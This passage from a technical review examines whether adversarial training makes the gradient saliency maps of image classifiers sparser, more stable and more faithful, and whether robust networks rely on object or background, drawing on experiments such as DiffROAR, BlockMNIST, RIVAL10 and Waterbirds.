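Sorting discards the pixels' positions. Suppose the first two of the five pixels show the object and the other three show the background. The maps (8, 1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1, 8) both have an index of 0.68, although 90% of the total value lies on the object in the first map and none in the second.

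### Two measures of stability

Input-side stability is how little the map changes when someone adds a little noise to the image without changing the prediction. Researchers often measure it with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical maps. Sparsity can raise this score by itself, because two almost entirely black maps look alike even if their few bright pixels are in different places. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024) encountered this problem in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* when they compared the maps of separately trained networks. A sparsified version of SmoothGrad had a high SSIM but highlighted different regions for different networks.

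Output-side stability compares the change in the map with the change in the classifier's output. Relative output stability (ROS) is

ROS = max over x′ of ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖

where φ is the map, z is the list of class scores, and x′ ranges over slightly altered images with the same predicted class. (A small minimum value for the denominator prevents division by zero.) Lower values are better.

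A robust network can do badly on this measure even if its map hardly changes. Suppose a small alteration changes an ordinary network's map by 40% and its class scores by 4, for a ratio of 0.1. If the same alteration changes a robust network's map by 20% and its scores by 1, the ratio is 0.2. The robust network's map changed half as much, but its ROS is twice as high because its scores changed even less. Sparse maps are also at a disadvantage because the formula divides each change by the entry's original value. An entry that rises from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as a 100% change, though no viewer would notice it.

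### Why an ℓ∞ budget leads to sparse gradients

Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst allowed version of each image. For a small change δ, the loss is approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ δᵢ ∂L/∂xᵢ

Under an ℓ∞ budget, each δᵢ can be anything between −ε and ε. The most harmful choice moves every pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss, so each value adds ε|∂L/∂xᵢ|:

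max L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖₁

The training therefore approximately minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. With an ℓ2 budget, the same steps give a penalty on the gradient's Euclidean length, ε‖∇L(x)‖₂.

Only the ℓ1 penalty pushes the gradient towards a few pixels. Take an image with two pixels, 1 and 0.8, and two linear classifiers that both give it a score of about 1:

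| Weights | ℓ1 norm | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (0.61, 0.49) | 1.10 | 0.78 |

The ℓ1 penalty is smaller for the classifier that uses one pixel, and the ℓ2 penalty is smaller for the one that uses both. Neither penalty depends on whether the chosen pixel lies on the object.

The penalty applies to the gradient of the loss, while most saliency maps show the gradient of a class score. Gong and colleagues instead map the predicted probability p of the correct class. For the usual loss, −log p, the loss gradient is −∇p/p, so the penalty also applies to their maps. (Their paper multiplies by p instead of dividing, but this makes little difference once p is close to 1.)

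The approximation also gets worse as the change grows. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an ℓ∞ budget of only 1/255 per value allows a change with a Euclidean length of 1.5. When Gong and colleagues added the penalty directly to ordinary training, the maps did not become structured. They attribute this to the difficulty of optimising such an objective. Another possible reason is that an attack also depends on how the loss behaves further from the image, which the first-order formula leaves out.

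Chalasani, Chen and colleagues had already measured the increase in sparsity with the Gini index in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2020), and had given a theoretical explanation for linear classifiers. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, also credit them with a formula for Integrated Gradients in a network with a single layer, whose score is H(w·x) for some function H:

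IGᵢ = [H(w·x) − H(w·x′)] × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)wᵢ / (w·(x − x′))

Here x′ is the baseline image. The formula divides the total change in the score among the pixels in proportion to their weighted changes. A pixel with zero weight gets zero in both this map and the plain gradient map, so sparse weights make both maps sparse.

### A theorem for wide two-layer networks

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to binary classifiers with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The training objective is the sum of the average loss on n examples, a term for how far an attack within the budget ε can push the output towards the wrong label, and λ times the usual weight decay.

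The theorem describes what happens as the numbers of examples and hidden units grow without limit while ε and λ shrink to zero. The trained networks, or at least a subsequence of them, then approach a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such classifiers, it minimises

average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ + α[f]

where α is the limit of λ/ε and [f] measures the complexity of f by the smallest weight decay cost at which an infinitely wide network can represent it. When several classifiers are equally good at the task, the training thus selects one with a small average ℓ1 gradient norm and low complexity.

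A two-dimensional example shows this selection. In the middle of the plane, both labels are equally likely, so any boundary there is equally good. Ordinary training produced a wildly oscillating boundary. Training with an ℓ∞ budget produced one with long stretches parallel to the axes, where the gradient depends on only one of the two inputs. Training with an ℓ2 budget also produced a simpler boundary, but it ran roughly diagonally, so both inputs mattered.

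The conditions of the theorem are demanding. With m hidden units, the sum

log^(3/2)(n) / (ε√n) + 1 / (ε√m)

must go to zero, so the budget has to shrink slowly, and λ/ε must approach a positive, finite number. Lunk and colleagues suggest m = n and ε = λ = n^(−1/3). The sum is then about 6.1 for a thousand examples and still 5.2 for a million, so the theorem says little about any particular training set. It also assumes that training comes very close to the best possible weights. In addition, the objective matches standard adversarial training only for special loss functions, which don't include the cross-entropy loss used in practice.

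The penalty can also make the gradient too sparse. Lunk and colleagues point out that the entire gradient can become zero for images far from the decision boundary. A confidently classified image would then have a blank map, as under saturation.

Their experiments suggest that the effect extends beyond the cases the theorem covers. They measured sparsity with Hoyer's index, which ranges from 0 to 1 and, like the Gini index, doesn't change if the whole gradient is multiplied by a constant. A two-layer network with 4,096 hidden units, trained to tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10, scored 0.12 after ordinary training, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 after training with their own objective.

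Larger ℓ∞ budgets led to sparser gradients in two sets of deep networks: ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with five runs per budget, and existing ResNet50 networks for ImageNet. Even small budgets, which left accuracy comparable to that of ordinary training, made the gradients sparser and reduced their ℓ1 norm. In further tests on CIFAR-10, weight decay alone had almost no effect on sparsity. Training with ℓ2 budgets reduced the ℓ1 norm but did not make the gradients sparser, as the theory predicts. The gradient entries were close to zero rather than exactly zero.

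For a photograph of a hummingbird, the robust networks' maps for "goldfish" and "tennis ball" were also sparser and more structured. This is only one illustration, but it shows that a network can produce a clean map for a class that isn't in the picture.

### Three ways of training the same network

Bhusal and colleagues compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an added layer that smooths the network's feature maps. They wanted to reduce the curvature of the class score, which limits how much a gradient map can change. For a single-layer network, they derive the bound

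‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ ≤ max|H″| ‖w‖² ‖x′ − x‖

where H″ is the second derivative of H. The ripple in the earlier two-pixel example shows the effect of high curvature. Raising the background pixel from 0 to 0.03 lowers its gradient from 5 to about 0.35. The bound requires a smooth function H, which rules out ReLU, so for the networks they tested it is only a motivation.

The added layer comes after the network's first block. It blurs each feature map with a fixed 3×3 Gaussian filter, mixes the blurred maps with learned weights and adds the result to the unblurred maps A:

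output = A + Conv₁ₓ₁(Gaussian(A))

Blurring weakens fine fluctuations that would otherwise carry over into the gradient, while the unblurred maps preserve detail that the network needs. Because this layer is part of the classifier, the saliency map is still the classifier's exact gradient, whereas FORGrad filters the gradient after it is computed.

They trained networks on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, and computed maps for 1,000 test images per dataset that all three versions classified correctly. These are the results for the plain gradient, with accuracy on unaltered images:

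| Dataset and measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST: Gini index | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST: ROS (lower is better) | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST: accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10: Gini index | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10: ROS | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10: accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Imagenette: Gini index | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
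| Imagenette: ROS | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Imagenette: accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |

Sparsity rose substantially on the two sets of small images but hardly at all on Imagenette. The likely reason is the budget, which was 0.1 per pixel value for the small images but only 1/255, about 25 times smaller, for Imagenette. Even with this small budget, the Imagenette network lost 25.5 points of accuracy, and another 4.2 with the filter. Its accuracy under attack rose only from 1.6% to 12.2%, or 13.5% with the filter.

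The sparser maps were not clearly more faithful. Bhusal and colleagues scored them with the ROAD deletion test, where a higher score is better. For the plain gradient, adversarial training changed the score from 0.22 to 0.21 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10, and left it at 0.13 on Imagenette. With the filter, the scores on the three datasets were 0.23, 0.24 and 0.19, respectively.

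### How large are the stability differences?

Bhusal and colleagues report that adversarial training improves sparsity and input-side stability but can harm output-side stability. For the plain gradient, ROS rose by 19% on Fashion-MNIST, 9% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on Imagenette. For Integrated Gradients, it rose by 27%, 5% and less than 1% on the same datasets, respectively. The filter reversed about two-thirds of the plain gradient's increase on Fashion-MNIST and four-fifths on Imagenette, but almost none of it on CIFAR-10.

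The paper doesn't report how much these scores vary between training runs, but its comparison of filters gives a rough idea. Bhusal and colleagues also tried a mean filter, which weights all nine values in the 3×3 window equally. According to their appendix, the Gaussian's width depends on image size. This makes it so wide that its nine weights differ by less than 5%, so the two filters are practically the same. On Imagenette, however, the network with the Gaussian filter scored 2.77 and the one with the mean filter scored 2.52. This difference of 0.25 is larger than the 0.14 between ordinary and adversarial training on Imagenette, which could therefore easily be due to chance.

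For the plain gradient on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the two filters differed by 0.39 and 0.05, much less than the increases of 2.09 and 0.22 from adversarial training. Those increases are therefore probably real. The evidence for Integrated Gradients is weaker, because the filters differed by about as much as the training methods did, or more. The paper also gives two ROS values for Integrated Gradients on the same filtered CIFAR-10 network, 4.36 and 4.16, one worse and one better than the ordinary network's 4.25.

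A real increase in ROS doesn't necessarily mean that the maps change more. When Bhusal and colleagues added noise to the images, the adversarially trained networks' maps changed less than the ordinary networks' maps on all three datasets, and the filter made them even more stable. The higher ROS and the steadier maps could both occur if adversarial training steadied the class scores more than it steadied the maps. Separate figures for the changes in the maps and in the scores would settle this, but ROS combines them.

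### What people thought of the maps

Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision to rate plain gradient maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The students didn't know which network had produced each map. They rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with filter |
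|---|---|---|---|
| The map gives enough information to understand the decision | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Based on the map, I trust the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

When participants saw all three maps side by side, 58% found the one from the filtered network easiest to understand, 27% chose the one from adversarial training alone, and 15% chose the one from ordinary training. Some described the maps from adversarial training as sharper but missing parts of the object.

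These ratings are good evidence that the maps look better, but they measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. The trust ratings call for caution because, on both datasets, the networks with the more trusted maps misclassify about twice as many unaltered images as the ordinary network does. The filter also raised trust by only 0.06 points over adversarial training alone.

### Choosing the penalty

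Gong and colleagues used the link between attacks and gradient penalties in reverse, first choosing a penalty that would give the map a desired structure and then deriving the matching attack. To get connected highlights, for example, they divided the image into patches and penalised the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the patches' gradients. The matching attack limits the Euclidean length of the change within each patch. They also tried an elastic net penalty, which combines the ℓ1 norm with the squared Euclidean length, to make the sparse pattern more stable.

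On Imagenette, an EfficientNet had a Gini index of 0.465 after ordinary training and 0.567 with a small ℓ1 penalty, while its accuracy rose from 89.0% to 90.5%. Greater sparsity therefore does not always come with the heavy loss of accuracy that Bhusal and colleagues found, although the two studies used different networks and attacks. A penalty ten times as strong raised the index to 0.655 and lowered accuracy to 78.9%.

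The sparsest maps were not the most informative. Gong and colleagues retrained networks on images without the highest-ranked pixels and on images without the lowest-ranked pixels, then subtracted the first accuracy from the second. A larger difference means the map was better at ranking predictive pixels highly. As the ℓ1 penalty grew, this difference fell from 2.95 to 1.97 percentage points, close to the 1.81 of ordinary training. The elastic net reached 3.24 with intermediate sparsity (a Gini index of 0.574).

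Gong and colleagues also compared the maps with human gaze, using bird photographs for which experts' eye movements had been recorded. Without any penalty, the top 5% of pixels in the saliency map and the gaze map overlapped by 33.4%. Adversarial training with a plain ℓ2 penalty had practically no effect, giving overlaps between 31.8% and 34.2% depending on its strength. They suggest that the network may use features that help identify the bird but that experts don't look at. They did not report this comparison for the ℓ1 penalty, which would have better tested whether sparsity brings the highlights closer to human attention.

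The overlap rose to 50.6% when they used the gaze maps during training, penalising gradients where the experts had paid little attention and encouraging them where the experts had looked most. Accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. The higher overlap shows that training can steer a map towards chosen regions, but it is not evidence that robust networks' maps match human gaze on their own, since the training rewarded that match.

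### Sensitivity to a method's settings

Many saliency methods have settings that users choose by trial and error, such as the number of noisy copies in SmoothGrad. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) tested how much these choices affect the maps of ordinary and robust networks. It compared GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 with a robust version of each, using 1,735 ImageNet photographs that all four networks classified correctly. The robust versions were much less accurate overall (50.9% compared with 68.9% for GoogLeNet, and 56.3% compared with 75.6% for ResNet-50).

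Robust networks had more stable SmoothGrad maps than ordinary networks. Their maps stayed almost identical when the number of noisy copies of the image rose from 50 to anything between 100 and 800, while the ordinary networks' maps changed more. If the gradient hardly varies between copies, averaging over more of them changes the map little. The robust networks' maps from Meaningful Perturbation, which searches for the smallest area that destroys the prediction when blurred, also depended less on the method's settings.

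However, methods that cover whole regions of the image often produced maps that were no more stable for robust networks. These methods include Sliding Patch, which moves a square over the image and records how the prediction changes, and LIME, which hides random groups of neighbouring pixels. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this is because adversarial training protects against small changes to individual pixels, not against the removal of whole patches.

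They also found that SmoothGrad makes an ordinary network's map look more like the plain gradient map of its robust counterpart. For one photograph, the SSIM between the two maps rose from 0.52 without averaging to 0.67 with 50 copies and 0.74 with 800. Bansal and colleagues warn that averaging can hide real differences between classifiers. Part of the increase may arise because smooth maps score as more similar to each other. Either way, a user who saw only the two clean maps could conclude that the networks worked similarly, although their accuracies differ by almost 20 points.

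## Whether a robust model relies on the object

Tests that alter the background suggest that many robust networks rely on it more than ordinary networks do. Yet adversarially trained networks have cleaner gradient maps, and the highlights often trace the object. These maps show that a network relies on the object and ignores the background only if they are faithful, so that a dark background in the map means the background has little effect on the prediction. There is good evidence that adversarial training makes gradient maps more faithful in some respects.

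### Keeping the brightest or the darkest pixels

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption that pixels with larger gradients matter more for the prediction. Their test, DiffROAR, extends ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test:

1. Compute the gradient map of every training and test image, and rank the pixels by absolute value.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom k%. Set all other pixels to zero.
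3. Train a new network on each copy and measure its accuracy on test images with the same treatment.
4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first.

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

A positive score means the brightest pixels in the map carry more information about the class than the darkest ones. A random ranking scores zero on average.

Ordinary ResNets did worse than random on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-10, a set of 80,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes. For k below 40%, new networks learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest. Adversarially trained ResNets scored clearly above zero, and larger attack budgets raised their scores further. The contrast was similar for three other convolutional networks, which at k = 20% scored about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points after ordinary training and about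 15 after adversarial training.

Networks without adversarial training sometimes had positive scores too. A simple fully connected network trained on photographs of house numbers did, although robust versions scored 10 to 30 points higher at k = 10%.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that in DiffROAR, as in ROAR, the retrained network may learn different features from the original. When they skipped the retraining, the contrast between ordinary and robust models remained for ResNets but disappeared for fully connected networks, where both had positive scores. They attribute the inconsistency to the masked images, which are unlike the images used to train the original networks.

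DiffROAR also doesn't test whether the highlighted pixels lie on the object. If water helps to predict ships, a map that highlights water will score well, because keeping those pixels will help the new network. The results therefore suggest that robust networks' gradients pick out informative pixels, some of which may belong to the background.

### Images with an uninformative block

Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST as a test with a known answer. Each image has two blocks of 28×28 pixels, stacked vertically in random order. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The null block contains a square pattern unrelated to the class.

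Ordinary and robust networks both classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. Almost all their predictions stayed the same when the researchers blanked out the null block, so neither kind of network relied on it. Yet the ordinary networks' gradient maps highlighted both blocks, while the maps of robust networks trained with an ℓ2 budget highlighted only the digit. In this case, it is correct to infer from a robust network's map that the network relies on the object.

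Shah and colleagues attribute the ordinary maps to what they call feature leakage. The digit is in the top block in half the images and in the bottom block in the other half, so the network has to respond to digits in both places. The gradient on the null block may therefore show how the score would change if strokes of a digit appeared there. To test this, the researchers trained networks on images with the digit always on top. The ordinary networks' maps then highlighted only the top block. These networks also recognised digits in the bottom block with only about 55% accuracy, barely better than guessing.

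Leakage differs from gradient noise because the gradient may correctly reflect the model's sensitivity to something that could be in the image but isn't. SmoothGrad did not remove leakage at any of three noise levels. Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and a method that covers parts of the image also highlighted the null block in ordinary networks, but not in robust ones. In photographs, leakage might highlight an empty patch of grass because dogs often stand in that part of the frame.

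Leakage can provably occur in a simplified setting where the input has several positions and the signal can appear only in the first half of them. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and small enough noise in the data, there is a classifier with the largest possible margin whose gradient is equally large at every position where the signal can appear and zero everywhere else. In an experiment with ten positions, ordinary networks with 10,000 hidden units gave equal weight to all five possible signal positions. A robust network trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.35 highlighted only the position that contained the signal.

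A small calculation suggests how adversarial training could do this. Suppose the signal is +1 or −1 at one of the five positions, the other four contain 0, and the classifier takes the sign of the sum. The gradient of the sum is 1 at all five positions. If the signal is +1, an attack that lowers every position by 0.35 changes the sum from 1 to −0.75 and reverses the prediction. Now suppose the classifier first moves each value 0.35 closer to zero, setting anything smaller than that to zero. Under the same attack, the four empty positions contribute nothing to the sum. The signal falls from 1 to 0.65 and contributes 0.30, so the prediction stays correct. The gradient of this classifier's sum is 1 at the signal and 0 at the empty positions.

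Shah and colleagues leave open how adversarial training suppresses leakage in larger networks. BlockMNIST also can't show what a robust network does with a background that helps to predict the class, because the null block carries no information about the class. The backgrounds of photographs usually do carry such information, as the ImageNet-9 experiments found.

Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, reached a less favourable conclusion about faithfulness. Their test adds a scaled-down copy of the saliency map to the image and measures how much accuracy falls. A faithful map should cause a large fall, because it changes the most important pixels most. Robust networks generally did not have more faithful maps on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images, even though their maps looked more plausible. The exception was a Bayesian network, which represents its weights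 as probability distributions, and which consistently did better than the others with the plain gradient.

This is weak evidence about adversarial training, because Nielsen and colleagues compared an ordinary network with the Bayesian one and one trained on noisy images. Their test may also disadvantage robust networks. Adding a gradient map to an image resembles an attack, so a robust network should lose little accuracy even if its map is perfectly faithful.

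### Noise on the object or the background

A more direct way to study reliance is to damage one part of the image and measure how much accuracy falls. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) did this with RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. They gave each network a new final layer for the ten classes and left its other weights unchanged. They then added random noise at seven strengths to either the object or the background.

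A network that relies mainly on the object should lose more accuracy when the noise is on the object. Their measure of this is relative foreground sensitivity (RFS):

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 min(ā, 1 − ā))

Here a_bg is the accuracy with noise on the background, a_fg is the accuracy with noise on the object, and ā is their average. Suppose a network scores 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object. The average is 70%, and the largest possible difference with that average is 60 points (100% and 40%). The actual difference is 20 points, so RFS is 20/60, or about 0.33. Dividing by the largest possible difference allows a fairer comparison between networks that tolerate noise well and networks that don't.

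Robust ResNets had the lowest RFS of all the groups tested, far below that of ordinary ResNets. The other groups included vision transformers and networks trained with CLIP or with SimCLR, a method that learns from unlabelled images. Robust ResNets and SimCLR also lost the most accuracy when grey replaced the background. The robust networks still did fairly well on unaltered photographs, with the robust ResNet50 classifying 93.8% correctly, compared with 99.1% for the ordinary one.

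Noise and grey areas are unlike natural backgrounds, so part of the loss may occur because the image is unusual rather than because information is missing. However, the noise result did not depend on the size of the background. The trends were nearly identical when the researchers fixed the total Euclidean length of the noise so that larger regions did not receive more of it.

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues also measured how well saliency maps overlapped with the object's outline. On average, the overlap was similar across networks despite the large differences in RFS. The maps of robust ResNets aligned closely with the object even though these networks were relatively insensitive to noise on it. Comparing the maps alone would therefore not have shown how much more the robust networks depended on the background.

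But these were coarse Grad-CAM maps rather than input gradients, so the study doesn't show that a robust network's gradient map can lie on the object while the network relies on the background. The Grad-CAM maps also weren't always misleading. Those that aligned worst with the object highlighted water and coasts for ships, and twigs and branches for birds. In both classes, the networks were often more sensitive to noise on the background than on the object.

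### Twenty robust networks

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested whether networks rely on the object by replacing the background. They compared each of twenty adversarially trained ImageNet networks with an ordinary network of the same design. The twenty were ResNet18 and ResNet50 models, with each design trained at five ℓ2 budgets and five ℓ∞ budgets.

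One test measured the background gap on ImageNet-9, which is the accuracy lost when an object's background comes from a random class instead of its own. Another used Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water, where the task is to tell land birds from water birds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. The gap here is the difference in accuracy between test images with matching and mismatched backgrounds.

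| Robust networks with a larger gap than the ordinary network | ℓ2 budget | ℓ∞ budget |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

When random backgrounds replaced backgrounds from the right class on ImageNet-9, the ResNet50 trained with the largest ℓ2 budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet50.

Lower overall accuracy may explain some of this difference. The robust ResNet50 in that comparison scored 56.1% on ImageNet and the ordinary one 75.8%, and Xiao and colleagues had found that less accurate networks tend to depend more on the background. But accuracy is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The four networks with the two smallest ℓ2 budgets lost only 1.7 to 4.3 points on ImageNet, and at least three of them must be among the nine with larger gaps. The ℓ∞ networks were also about as accurate as the corresponding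 ℓ2 networks, but only half of the ℓ∞ networks had larger gaps.

For the Waterbirds test, the researchers trained a new final layer for each network on images where the background usually predicts the right answer. The test therefore measures how easily a classifier built on the robust network's features comes to depend on the background. The original ImageNet classifier may have depended on the background to a different degree.

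Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi also used ObjectNet, a set of household objects that people photographed in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Robust networks were less accurate than standard networks on ImageNet, and their accuracy fell short by a larger proportion on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise and similar damage to ordinary ImageNet photographs, the proportion was roughly the same as on ImageNet. They conclude that robust networks have particular trouble when familiar associations between object and surroundings no longer hold. But the unusual rotations and viewpoints could also explain the larger drop, so ObjectNet is weaker evidence about backgrounds than ImageNet-9.

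The results for ℓ2 budgets also held for five other architectures, including VGG and DenseNet, but those for ℓ∞ budgets remained mixed. In some tests of a wider ResNet50, ℓ∞ training even seemed to reduce reliance on the background.

### Why robust training can favour the background

An ℓ2 attack can change an image only by a limited total amount. It can put all of that change on the object if the network uses nothing else, but has to divide it between the object and the background if the network uses both. Using the background can therefore make a network harder to fool, even though the background is a less reliable feature than the object.

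Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi prove a version of this for linear regression. The outcome depends only on core features, such as those of the object, but spurious features go along with them in the data. Both kinds of feature follow a normal distribution. With weights θ, the expected loss under attack is

L(θ) = (1 − 2/π) σ_θ² + (√(2/π) σ_θ + ε‖θ‖)²

where σ_θ² is the expected squared error without an attack and ε is the budget. For an ℓ2 attack, ‖θ‖ is the Euclidean length of the weights. For an ℓ∞ attack, it is their ℓ1 norm. Without an attack, the best weights are zero on all the spurious features. Under attack, the best weights also have to keep ‖θ‖ small, and they may no longer be zero there.

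A simplified version with two features makes the effect easier to see. Suppose the core feature x₁ and the spurious feature x₂ each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the outcome is x₁ plus independent noise. Instead of the exact loss above, take the ordinary expected squared error plus 0.5 times a penalty on the weights. Apart from a constant, the quantity to minimise is

(w₁ − 1)² + 1.6(w₁ − 1)w₂ + w₂² + 0.5 × penalty

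These are the best weights, with the last row showing what happens when every value of x₂ is twice as large:

| Penalty | Core weight w₁ | Spurious weight w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Squared ℓ2 norm | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| ℓ1 norm | 0.75 | 0 |
| ℓ1 norm, x₂ doubled | 0.58 | 0.10 |

The squared ℓ2 penalty again favours spreading the weight over both features. It shrinks the weight on the core feature, and putting weight on the correlated spurious feature recovers some of the lost accuracy. The ℓ1 penalty does not favour moving weight to the spurious feature, which is the poorer predictor.

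This changes when the spurious feature has a larger scale, because a small weight then has a larger effect on the prediction. In this example, the ℓ1 penalty makes the spurious weight non-zero once x₂ is more than 1.25 times its original size. The same applies to an ℓ∞ attack, which can change every feature by the same amount, because that change is proportionally smaller for a large-scale feature. For example, a tiny change to each pixel may blur the features of a bird without making the sea behind it look like a forest.

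Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi found that both kinds of adversarial training reduced relative sensitivity to the object on RIVAL10. On Salient ImageNet-1M, which has 1,000 classes and marks the core regions of each image, only ℓ2 training had a comparable effect. To explain the difference, they conjecture that the background's effective scale is lower on Salient ImageNet-1M because, with so many similar classes, a smaller change is enough to make a background suit the wrong class. They did not measure this scale directly.

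An experiment on CIFAR-10 supports the idea that a spurious feature can help against attacks. The researchers tinted most images from five classes red and most images from the other five green, then trained networks on them without adversarial training. When the tint was more strongly associated with the class, the networks were more accurate under attack on test images with the same association. Accuracy under attack improved by up to four times as much as accuracy without an attack.

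The theorem applies only to a linear model with normally distributed data, and it assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input. In a photograph they can overlap, as when the colour of the light affects both the bird and the water. The theorem also describes the expected loss rather than training on a finite set of images. It shows that adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features, but not that this must happen in a deep network.

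Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found conditions under which the opposite happens. They studied two-class linear classifiers with one feature that always matches the label and a spurious feature that matches it only some of the time. To simplify the analysis, they trained a classifier on clean data, used its gradient to alter the data once, and trained a second classifier on the altered data. They tested the second classifier on data where the spurious feature no longer predicted the label.

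When the spurious association was moderate, ℓ∞ changes reduced reliance on the spurious feature in a broad range of settings. When the association was very strong, they did so only if the core feature was easier to separate into two classes than the spurious one. Experiments with standard adversarial training gave similar results, but only on synthetic data. These findings could help explain why the results for ℓ∞ networks in the earlier study were so mixed. But Wang and colleagues find that the trade-off persists in many cases.

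### Comparing the map with the reliance

A robust network can rely more on the background and still have more faithful gradients, as long as its gradient map also highlights the background. In the two-feature example, training with the squared ℓ2 penalty gives a map of (0.53, 0.25). This map is correct, even though the spurious feature is about half as bright as the core feature.

The background can look less important than it is, as in the last row of the table. The spurious weight is 0.10, so the spurious feature is about 18% as bright as the core feature in the map. But it varies twice as much, so its typical effect on the prediction is about 36% of the core feature's. The gradient correctly measures the rate of change, but it understates the influence of a feature that varies a lot. If backgrounds vary a lot, a robust network's map might be nearly dark on a background that strongly affects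 the prediction.

Edges also make it hard to tell from a saliency map whether a robust model relies on the object. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that the loss gradients of robust networks generally concentrate on image edges. Photographers often keep the object in focus and blur the background. A map that followed the sharpest edges would then lie on the object, even if the network also used the colour of the blurred background.

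A network can also be deliberately trained to produce gradient maps unrelated to the classification task. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) added a loss term to ordinary training that pushed the input gradients towards an arbitrary patch in the top left corner of every image. The networks classified as accurately as before, but the change also made their SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps uninterpretable. Adversarial training doesn't reward such a pattern, so this result isn't evidence that robust networks' maps are arbitrary.

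Settling the question would require testing the same networks for both where their input gradients lie and how much the background matters. No published study appears to do this for ordinary and adversarially trained networks on natural photographs, although one may exist. Shah and colleagues made the comparison on BlockMNIST, where the background was useless by design. The RIVAL10 study measured how much networks relied on the background in photographs, but it used Grad-CAM maps instead of input gradients.

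RIVAL10 has the object outlines such a study would need. One could compute the share of each network's gradient that falls on the object, then place the same objects on several backgrounds and record how often the prediction changes. If robust networks had a larger share on the object than standard networks but changed their predictions more often, a larger share would not show that a model relies more on the object. If their gradients moved onto the background when the predictions depended on it, the maps would correctly reflect that reliance. Comparing networks of similar accuracy would help separate the effect of robust training from the effect of lower accuracy.

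### A map of a different model

Even a perfectly faithful saliency map of a robust network doesn't explain the ordinary network that the robust one replaces. Adversarial training produces new weights and is meant to change how the network behaves. Nielsen and colleagues raise a similar objection to retraining tests such as ROAR, which also produce new weights.

In the two-feature example, the ordinary model uses only the core feature, with weights of (1, 0), while the model trained with the squared ℓ2 penalty has weights of (0.53, 0.25). Someone who used the second model's map to explain the ordinary model would wrongly conclude that the ordinary model relies on the spurious feature. Conversely, if an ordinary network relied on snow and adversarial training removed that reliance, the robust network's clean map would not show the ordinary network's reliance on snow.

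On BlockMNIST, ordinary and robust networks both relied on the digit, but only the robust network's map made this clear. Using that map to judge both networks would have given the right answer. But the researchers knew that both relied on the digit because they had blanked out the null block and checked the predictions. Without such a check, the robust network's map can't show whether the ordinary network works the same way.

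The objection no longer holds if the robust network is the one people will use, because its map then describes the right model. Bhusal and colleagues take this approach when they recommend changing the training to obtain more trustworthy maps. But choosing the robust network also means accepting its lower accuracy on ordinary photographs and any greater reliance on the background. A hospital that chose a robust network for its clean maps, for example, would still need to test whether the network's predictions changed when the same signs of disease appeared in scans from another hospital.
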